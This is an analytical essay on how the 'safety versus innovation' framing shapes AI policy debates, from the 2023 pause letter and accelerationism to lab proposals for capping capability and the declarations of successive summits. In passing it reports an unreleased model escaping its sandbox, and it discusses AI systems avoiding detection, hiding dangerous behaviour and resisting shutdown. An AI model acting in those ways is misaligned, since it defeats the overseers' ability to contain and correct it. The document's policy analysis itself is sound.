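# Safety versus innovation: the framing in AI debates, its accuracy and its effects

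## What the framing claims and who uses it

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often present the decisions ahead as a choice between safety and innovation. For example, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told leaders that AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful managing. He then said that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. Superintelligence usually refers more narrowly to AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

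The exact wording is uncertain. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, also has "robust" in the quotation, but Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposes globalist regulation could still sign a strict national law. Both versions express the trade-off through the word "stifle", which presupposes that control and development conflict.

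At the same gathering, China's president, Xi Jinping, called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", as IANS reported. He also wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He did not present innovation and human control as conflicting aims in either remark.

The safety-versus-innovation framing presents choices about AI as if more safety must mean less innovation, or the reverse. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes it as a zero-sum game and finds it on both sides of the policy debate. On one side, it quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in 2025 that the AI future will not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". On the other, it quotes Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who said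 that a European Commission proposal to loosen digital rules "will let loose unsafe AI systems". Hickok's remark is the weaker example, because someone can believe that a particular rule protects people without believing that progress in general reduces safety.

### Four claims in one

The framing bundles together four claims that need separate evidence.

1. The technical claim is that a safer model is less useful. A chatbot that has learned to refuse questions about dangerous viruses may, for example, also turn away a nursing student who asks how a vaccine works.
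2. The regulatory claim is that rules reduce innovation. US officials and AI executives relied on it in September 2026 when they pressed the G20 group of large economies for lighter regulation, an episode covered in TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.
3. The competitive claim is that the cautious developer or country loses. A company that spends three more months on testing might find that its customers have gone to a rival.
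4. The organisational claim is that safety work delays products. A team that has to wait for a review of bias in its software may miss its launch date.

Speakers often don't separate these claims. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", warned that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which Sacks put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The warning depends on both the regulatory claim, that rules would slow American developers, and the competitive claim, that China would then overtake them. Showing that rules slow developers would not be enough to support the warning, because China might slow down too, or a lead of a few months might matter less than Sacks supposes.

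One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose safety training does not make a model less useful, but the tests take weeks. The technical claim is then false, but the organisational claim can still be true, and a rival that skips the tests can still win the market. Or suppose a government requires the same tests of every developer that sells in its country. The regulatory claim may be true because fewer products appear, but no developer in that market falls behind another for being careful. A foreign rival might still gain, which is one reason arguments about American rules so often turn into arguments about China.

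Participants in the debate also divide along these lines. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro opposes a government-imposed slowdown but rejects the technical claim. A more capable system could do more harm, Castro writes, but it could also be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints. Castro wants companies and governments to fund testing, containment and monitoring, and thinks a slowdown would deprive safety researchers of better tools for that work. Revell (2026) reports in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, disputed the regulatory claim before a panel of the US House of Representatives. Vogel's evidence included simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises.

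The industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, attributed the conflict between safety and innovation to financial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Goldman Sachs expected spending of more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and a laboratory has to outpace its competitors to earn a profit on such sums. This competitive claim would hold even if safety training did no damage to a model and no government passed any rule.

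### What "safety" and "innovation" mean

Safety can mean preventing catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI systems or their use in building biological weapons. It can also mean protecting people from everyday harm, such as a biased loan decision, fraud or a wrong medical answer. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, use one definition for the whole range, from catastrophic misuse to bias and disrupted labour markets. Other writers separate the meanings and set them against each other. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) mainly argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Its title sounds paradoxical mainly because "safety" refers to a movement against catastrophe, while "safe" refers to openness and dispersed power.

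The term "innovation" is no more precise. It may refer to new research, new products, or the wide adoption of existing products. At APEC, Xi spoke about adoption, urging the member economies to use AI to upgrade their industries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in research in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

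Suppose one witness at a hearing asks for more safety, meaning that laboratories should not train systems they cannot control. Another replies that this would slow innovation, meaning that hospitals would have to wait for software that reads scans. A limit on training the largest new models would leave today's scan-reading software on sale, so both witnesses could have what they want for the next few years. Some disagreement would remain if the medical tools of the 2030s depend on those larger models, but it would be narrower than the dispute they appeared to be having, and evidence could inform it.

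The meanings also affect whether safety seems to hinder innovation at all. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety is a condition of innovation. Their best example is about adoption. Robust security and institutional backing reassured users of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service, and so helped it spread through the economy. This example provides little evidence about whether safety work slows research. Their nuclear power example is harder to interpret. The Bataan plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on neglect of local risks. A critic of regulation could cite the same plant as an example of the harm caution does, since public fear about its safety helped keep it shut.

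Even the meaning of "regulation" shifts. Days before Trump's speech, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before exporting advanced AI chips to local customers. This is large-scale government control of AI, but people who use the framing seldom count it as a threat to innovation, presumably because it restrains rivals.

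### The groups in the debate

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from advanced AI. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now directs the AI Futures Project. He told Mills that AI cannot be scaled up safely at present and that the top companies should stop using their computing power to improve models. Other members work at those companies and hope to make the technology safer from the inside.

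The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with bias, accountability and harm from systems already in use. It includes academics and many of the civil society organisations that, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note, have been documenting bias, opacity and exclusion. The framing puts this community on the same side as the AI safety community because both want more restraint than companies would choose for themselves. However, network studies find that the two research fields are largely separate.

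Accelerationists believe faster AI progress is the best way to improve human welfare, and they oppose slowing it. Some belong to the effective accelerationism movement. The label fits fewer people than critics of accelerationism suggest. Castro opposes a slowdown but supports a good deal of safety research, and Sacks's warning is based more on rivalry with China than on a general theory of progress. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, treats this outlook as a greater danger than China.

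Responsible-AI staff within companies try to keep products fair, safe, transparent and accountable. They review planned features, test for bias and write the documentation. The organisational claim concerns these staff, whose colleagues may see their reviews as an obstacle to launching a finished product.

Finally, policymakers are the legislators, officials and heads of government who decide whether there will be rules. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that for years most of them, like most companies, saw no case for anything but a laissez-faire approach. Amodei runs a company with a large stake in such rules, but fairly concedes that AI's most drastic effects had not yet appeared, which made good policy hard to design even for those who wanted it.

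Many participants fit on neither side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and favours regulation, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, not least because Anthropic is winning the race it criticises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. He therefore rejects the usual question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, because it treats the risk as fixed.

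Both camps have funding and organised support. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) attributes much of the online hostility towards safety advocates in September 2026 to industry insiders and political groups who amplified it. Johnston also acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote the opposite message. Hyams sits on the board of one of these groups, a political fund that supports AI guardrails.

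### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The dispute is older than modern AI. In *Counterpoint*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2018, Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer described two general policies toward new technology. Under the precautionary principle, policymakers limit or ban a technology in advance if they judge its risks to society too great. Under what O'Sullivan and Thierer call permissionless innovation, policymakers let developers proceed mostly unhampered and correct or compensate for harm afterwards.

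O'Sullivan and Thierer favour the second policy, mainly because they argue that the harm caused by regulatory delay goes unseen. Patients injured by a harmful drug are visible and the regulator that approved it is blamed, but patients who die waiting for a good drug appear in no report. They attribute up to 15,000 deaths to the slow American approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, in the 1980s. For driverless cars, they cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a delay of 25% leads to 112,400. They add that companies move to countries with lighter rules, and that product liability, contract law and consumer protection already govern AI.

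The road figures depend on the assumption that driverless cars will be far safer than human drivers; O'Sullivan and Thierer mention a reduction in deaths of up to 90%. If early driverless cars were less safe than that, or if a few terrible crashes turned the public against them, some delay could save lives.

The case for precaution starts from irreversible harm. Its best-known statement is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Compensation after the event cannot make up for some losses, such as the extinction of a species. Defenders add that developers know most about the risks and profit from playing them down, so developers should have to show that a product is safe. Their standard example is also drug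 regulation. Around 1960 an American reviewer delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had approved it. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and complaints of a "drug lag" followed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find the same dispute over civilian nuclear power in the 1950s and over internet regulation around 2010.

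How reasonable it is to wait for evidence of harm depends largely on whether people get a second chance after the first serious failure. With most software they do, so waiting is often reasonable, but with a superintelligence that escaped human control they might not. The essay in Communications of the ACM sets aside "killer robots" and other existential threats as cases that may need more serious control. As stated, its argument covers most AI applications and leaves open the case that most worries the safety community.

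Castro objects that describing a frightening scenario does not show that it is likely. People once feared that self-replicating nanomachines would consume the world, or that a particle collider would create a black hole, and a principle that prohibited everything that raised such fears would forbid almost everything. Castro also maintains that nobody has an empirical basis for quantifying the risk of extinction from AI. Without such a basis, however, nobody can show that the risk is negligible either.

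### What each kind of evidence can show

Public statements and government documents show who uses the framing and how they word it, but they are poor evidence that it is accurate. For example, the lead of six to nine months over China is Sacks's estimate rather than a measurement.

Race models are mathematical models in which competing developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Their results follow from their assumptions, which usually include that safety slows development, so they cannot test the technical claim. An experiment with human players can test whether people behave as the model predicts, though the stakes are far lower than in a real AI laboratory.

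The technical claim is the easiest to test directly, because researchers can measure the same model's abilities before and after safety training. Each result applies only to the method and tests used, and may soon be out of date because models change quickly. Economists test the regulatory claim by comparing firms or countries before and after a new law. Few AI laws are old enough for this, so much of the evidence comes from fields such as medicines and data protection, and how far it applies to AI is a matter of judgement.

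Interviews and surveys inside companies show how reviews work in practice and who can stop a launch, but the staff who agree to talk may not be typical. In a field experiment, researchers can send legislators differently worded messages at random and compare the replies. This isolates the effect of the wording on replies, but not on votes. Polls reach far more people, but their results depend partly on how the questions are worded. Network analysis, which maps who writes with or cites whom, can measure how far apart two communities are, but researchers need other evidence to establish why they separated.

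## How the superintelligence debate sets safety against speed

The public argument about slowing AI took its present shape in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree on a pause. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

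The signatories objected to a race towards ever larger models that nobody, including the builders, could understand or reliably control. They wrote that they were not asking for "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. They also asked developers and policymakers to speed up other work, including auditing, liability rules and public funding for safety research. The letter therefore sets one direction of research against another, rather than safety against innovation.

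Two details of the letter help explain why many readers took it as a demand to stop AI altogether. The signatories wanted shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2023 nobody knew how to show that for a large language model, so a pause that lasted until somebody did could have gone on for years. The signatories also cited society's earlier restrictions on human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Most of those restrictions had no end date, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the six-month pause was only a beginning.

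### The accelerationist reply

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was already spreading on Twitter when the letter appeared. Its founders posted under pseudonyms such as Beff Jezos and drew on thermodynamics. Roughly, they held that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that people should help this process along instead of trying to direct it. The movement gained a much larger audience in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed Beff Jezos first among its "patron saints".

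Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that technology is the only unlimited source of growth and that intelligence drives technology. He therefore sees AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He says slowing AI "will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder".

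Andreessen's manifesto sets technology against stagnation. Andreessen lists several ideas as enemies, including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, and treats them as parts of a single six-decade campaign against technology. This is close to the purest form of the safety-versus-innovation framing. It groups the AI safety community, the AI ethics community and responsible-AI staff together, and does not distinguish between banning a product and testing it for faults. The framing also fits poorly with Andreessen's stated belief in "testing ideas empirically".

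Andreessen gives one number for the benefits, the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. If that holds for AI, delay mostly hurts people outside the industry, which is an argument against treating a slowdown as a loss to technology companies alone. But the estimate is an average over past innovations, so it can't be used to infer how much harm a particular new one might do.

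### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter appeal for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The poll is weak evidence because it comes from the campaign itself, but its wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

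The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause and applied it to models more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on pursuing superintelligence, rather than on models above a certain size, and sets conditions for lifting the ban instead of a date. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it says could bring about a "pro-human AI renaissance". A signatory can therefore consistently support more medical AI and oppose superintelligence.

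In practice, laboratories train general models and sell them for coding, medicine and research. Each stronger model is both a better tool and a step towards superintelligence, so somebody would have to decide how far a laboratory may go, and the statement leaves that open.

### What delay costs and what it might prevent

The strongest argument for speed is that advanced AI could save lives. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, more people will die for every year it is delayed. The argument for delay is that an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone.

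Suppose superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a far more generous assumption than Andreessen's list of car crashes and pandemics would suggest. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or roughly 0.7% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be a tenth as high.

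The benefits of AI, however large, do not by themselves justify building superintelligence quickly. The argument for speed succeeds if the risk of extinction is tiny or if delay would barely reduce it. Delay might well achieve little, because chips and training methods could keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends, and careless developers could ignore the pause and catch up with careful ones. If safety researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only postpone the danger.

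Estimates of the risk differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance were 10%, a year's delay would have to remove about 7% of that risk to break even on the generous assumption above. Castro replies, in the Center for Data Innovation essay, that extinction depends on a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, avoid detection and overcome the remaining physical and institutional barriers. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings, but not the whole. The objection works well against confident predictions of doom, but it is a weaker reason to think the probability very low, because the links are not independent. A system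 capable enough to acquire resources is probably also better at avoiding detection.

Safety advocates also argue that people might get no second chance, because a system that escaped control could stop them from switching it off or retraining it. This argument is persuasive for a system more capable than the people overseeing it, but much less so for earlier systems, which can fail in ways that people survive and learn from. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Optimists can point out that people noticed and responded, and pessimists that the containment failed against a system well short of superintelligence. The incident is reassuring only if dangerous behaviour keeps appearing early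 and visibly, and more capable systems may be better at hiding it.

### Positions that reject the opposition

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which focuses on the order in which technologies arrive rather than the overall speed of progress. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. For example, fast vaccine production would come before cheap tools for designing viruses, and reliable ways to detect deception in AI models would come before models that could deceive their overseers on a large scale. Some recent supporters prefer the name "defensive accelerationism" and emphasize speeding up protection.

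People who disagree about a pause can share this goal. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to hold back the largest models while auditing and safety research caught up, whereas Castro wants more testing and monitoring without holding anything back. Who is right depends partly on timing. If the dangerous system is two years away and the protective work needs five years, or three with more money, then funding alone will not get the protective work done first, and somebody has to slow the dangerous system. It is also hard to sort technologies into dangerous and protective. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

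Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, thinks the real disagreement is about control. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, and "stasis", a regulated, engineered world that values stability and control. Toner thinks it is fairer to criticise safety advocates for proposing some stasist policies than to call them anti-technology or afraid of risk, as critics often do. She describes them as early adopters who like long-shot bets.

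Toner's examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, efforts to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, and the push in 2023 to require licences for training frontier models. (Toner helped run two workshops on licensing that August and concluded that it was not feasible, at least then.) The most extreme example is a paper by Bostrom on the possibility that some invention would destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom wrote that preventing this would take real-time surveillance of the whole world.

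Toner also argues that advanced AI threatens dynamism. People could use it to seize power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually lose the ability to steer their own future. A vibrant machine economy in which people had no say would not be dynamic in Toner's sense, whereas the e/acc view holds that growth is good regardless of who or what produces it. Because of these threats, a dynamist has reasons to support some safety measures, particularly those that let many people act on what they know. These include transparency rules, whistleblower protections, independent audits and open models, with some added caution for the most capable models.

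This approach is more useful than the usual framing because it separates policies that the framing lumps together. A licence to train models and a duty to publish test results are both safety measures, but a critic with Postrel's outlook could oppose the licence and welcome the duty. Andreessen lists Postrel among the "patron saints", so the approach might also reach people who would ignore an appeal for caution. But it gives the least guidance where the stakes are highest, because anyone who believes that superintelligence is ruinous by default still has to decide whether to allow it. Toner concedes that if some inventions really are ruinous by default, humanity is probably in deep trouble, but suspects that the effects of most dangerous technologies depend heavily on how society handles them.

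Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of progress, wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (Roots of Progress) for readers who favour technology and dislike talk of doom. It describes one camp that emphasises dangers and wants progress to slow or stop, and another that dismisses the risks. Crawford argues for solutionism, which means admitting the risks and then working out how to solve them. In a reply to readers, Crawford called the choice between "safetyism and anti-safetyism" a false dichotomy and gave nuclear power as an example. Containment structures and other safety engineering helped to prevent any casualties in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Crawford thinks the mistake with nuclear power was a review and approval system in which the regulator had no incentive to balance costs against benefits.

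Some readers thought the two camps were caricatures. One wrote that even the strongest enthusiasts for AI object only to too much safety too soon, or to the wrong kind. Another complained that discussion of future dangers drew attention away from present harms such as biased systems and the use of artists' work without permission.

Crawford also agreed with a reader that stopping or pausing AI development would be bad, which makes solutionism less neutral than it sounds. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* imagined a world in which safe AI is possible but very hard. The first ten safety measures fail for complicated reasons, no simple test can show whether a system is safe, and a single mistake could doom humanity. Someone in that world who sincerely wanted a solution might begin by trying to halt AI progress. A halt does mean going slower, whatever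 its supporters call themselves. Whether it is a good idea depends on how hard the safety problem is, and a person's general attitude to progress is a poor guide to that.

### Laboratory leaders ask for limits

OpenAI's leaders used to argue against stopping the development of superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that preventing it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits were too large to give up, that the cost of building it was falling every year, and that a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work.

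By mid-2026 some AI leaders had become much more open to a slowdown. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate one at the frontier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Days earlier Anthropic had called for the option to pause. In July more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to help build a slowdown plan, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In September, amid resignations and public warnings by former researchers, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers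 to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage may make a pause in training somewhat easier for OpenAI to accept, but it does not show that the company's safety concerns were insincere.

Any shared limit needs a measure of how capable a model is. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

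OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. A commentator from the evaluation group METR, cited in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to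 come from using computing power more efficiently.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that their belief in human empowerment is "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits". They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could be loosened as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

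Altman and Brockman thus reject the idea that safety and progress are opposed, but they accept that caution can put a laboratory behind its competitors. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in training, which they date to September, came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. Their proposal would also give laboratories a reason to do safety research, because if a laboratory may not pass a threshold until it can monitor its models, better monitoring is the quickest way to a more capable model.

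That works only if somebody can refuse permission. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves when safeguards improve is still a limit, but it is a fairly accurate description of a system in which each company judges itself.

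Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he also wrote that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and that developers could easily game a limit based on it. Loss is measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs. According to figures The Rupture Brief took from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A cap on pretraining alone would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

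Each laboratory also measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which would partly supply the checker that Altman and Brockman left out. By then the two companies agreed that some limit was desirable and were arguing about how to measure it, a dispute that is much easier to settle than whether to choose safety or innovation.

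### Objections to a slowdown

Castro sees the latest warnings as more of the same, because Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a warning about extinction in 2023. That is a fair description of the warnings, but Castro overlooks a change in conduct. Altman also argued against stopping in 2023, whereas in 2026 OpenAI interrupted its own training.

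Castro's more substantial objection is that a slowdown would deny safety researchers better tools. The objection has some merit, but if the next generation of models were limited, researchers could still use the current one for safety work during a pause. The objection is strongest if current models are too weak to help much and the next generation would be strong enough to help but still too weak to be dangerous. Nobody has shown that such a stage exists, or that it would last long enough to be useful.

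Other critics, including Petti in the Reason essay on the "AI safety" movement, worry more about power. According to Toner, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard takes the potential of advanced AI seriously but considers centralised power a worse danger than a misaligned superintelligence. Some people in the safety community share this concern, and Toner credits Kokotajlo with promoting it there.

Whether a slowdown concentrates power depends on its design. An expensive licence keeps newcomers out and protects the companies that already have one, while a cap on the most capable models restrains the leaders and gives smaller developers time to catch up. The November proposals are caps, which should count in their favour with critics like Petti and Howard. But the leading companies are proposing them, and unless outsiders get a say, those companies will choose the measure, set the thresholds and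 decide whether they have complied.

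## How governments set safety against innovation

Governments could provide the outside check that the laboratories' own proposals lack, but the joint AI statements they signed between 2023 and early 2026 devoted less and less space to safety.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a common text with the European Union (EU). The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also said that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Governments that wanted light rules could therefore sign it, even though it focused more on safety than any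 later text in the series.

In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They supported the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, but did not explain how the three goals relate or which should take priority when they conflict.

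The French hosts named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The joint statement (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists "safe" fifth among seven adjectives for good AI and includes "making innovation in AI thrive" as a separate priority. But the signatories also praised the two earlier summits and wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", which is close to the opposite of the safety-versus-innovation framing. The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and too weak on national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped caring about risk.

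J. D. Vance's speech in Paris set safety against innovation much more directly. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that restrictions would favour established companies. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whom the rules benefit. That is a fair question to put to OpenAI or Anthropic, but answering it does little to show whether safety slows innovation.

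Near the end of the speech, Vance added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters". This claim is milder than the rest. Safety and innovation may compete for governments' attention even if safety testing never delays a product.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the word "safety" had disappeared from the declaration, which does not contain "risk" either (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). In a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The United States and Britain endorsed it, along with 88 other countries. Wiaterek and colleagues had hoped that the New Delhi summit would reconcile safety with development. They had already noticed a similar shift at a 2025 African summit in Kigali, where the declaration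 emphasised AI's potential for development and gave less attention to systemic risk.

The counts below cover the body of each declaration, without titles or lists of signatories.

| Summit | "Safety" | "Innovation" | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 12 | 2 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, 2024 | 8 | 3 | "inter-related goals" |
| Paris, 2025 | 4 | 3 | "making innovation in AI thrive" |
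| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 4 | "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, but the Seoul leaders mentioned safety about as often relative to length, so the fall in mentions of safety came in 2025 and 2026. Mentions of innovation hardly rose, and the New Delhi signatories wrote mostly about access to AI and its adoption. The claim that innovation displaced safety is therefore only roughly right.

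Some of the change may be due to who signed. A text acceptable to 90 countries, including Russia and Iran, is likely to be blander than one that a few allied leaders negotiate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

### The G7 texts

The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies has had a stable membership throughout the AI debate, so new signatories cannot explain changes in its language. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an essay for Lawfare, traces that language from 1982, when the French president François Mitterrand mentioned artificial intelligence in an address. The term then almost disappeared from G7 documents until 2016. Most of Kraus's sources are leaders' statements, ministerial declarations and action plans from 2016 to 2025.

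Kraus finds that the G7 has returned to the enthusiasm of its early documents on AI, though even in 2018 the leaders promised to encourage industry to deal with safety, bias and misuse. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 produced a code of conduct for developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves. The 2024 documents discussed both opportunities and risks. In June 2025, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. They did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons.

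That zero is Kraus's only word count, so the claim of a full circle rests on Kraus's reading of the earlier texts. The contrast between 2023 and 2025 is persuasive because the later statement omits the particular dangers named in the code of conduct. But some of the difference comes from the kind of document, since a code of conduct for developers would naturally discuss hazards more than a statement on prosperity.

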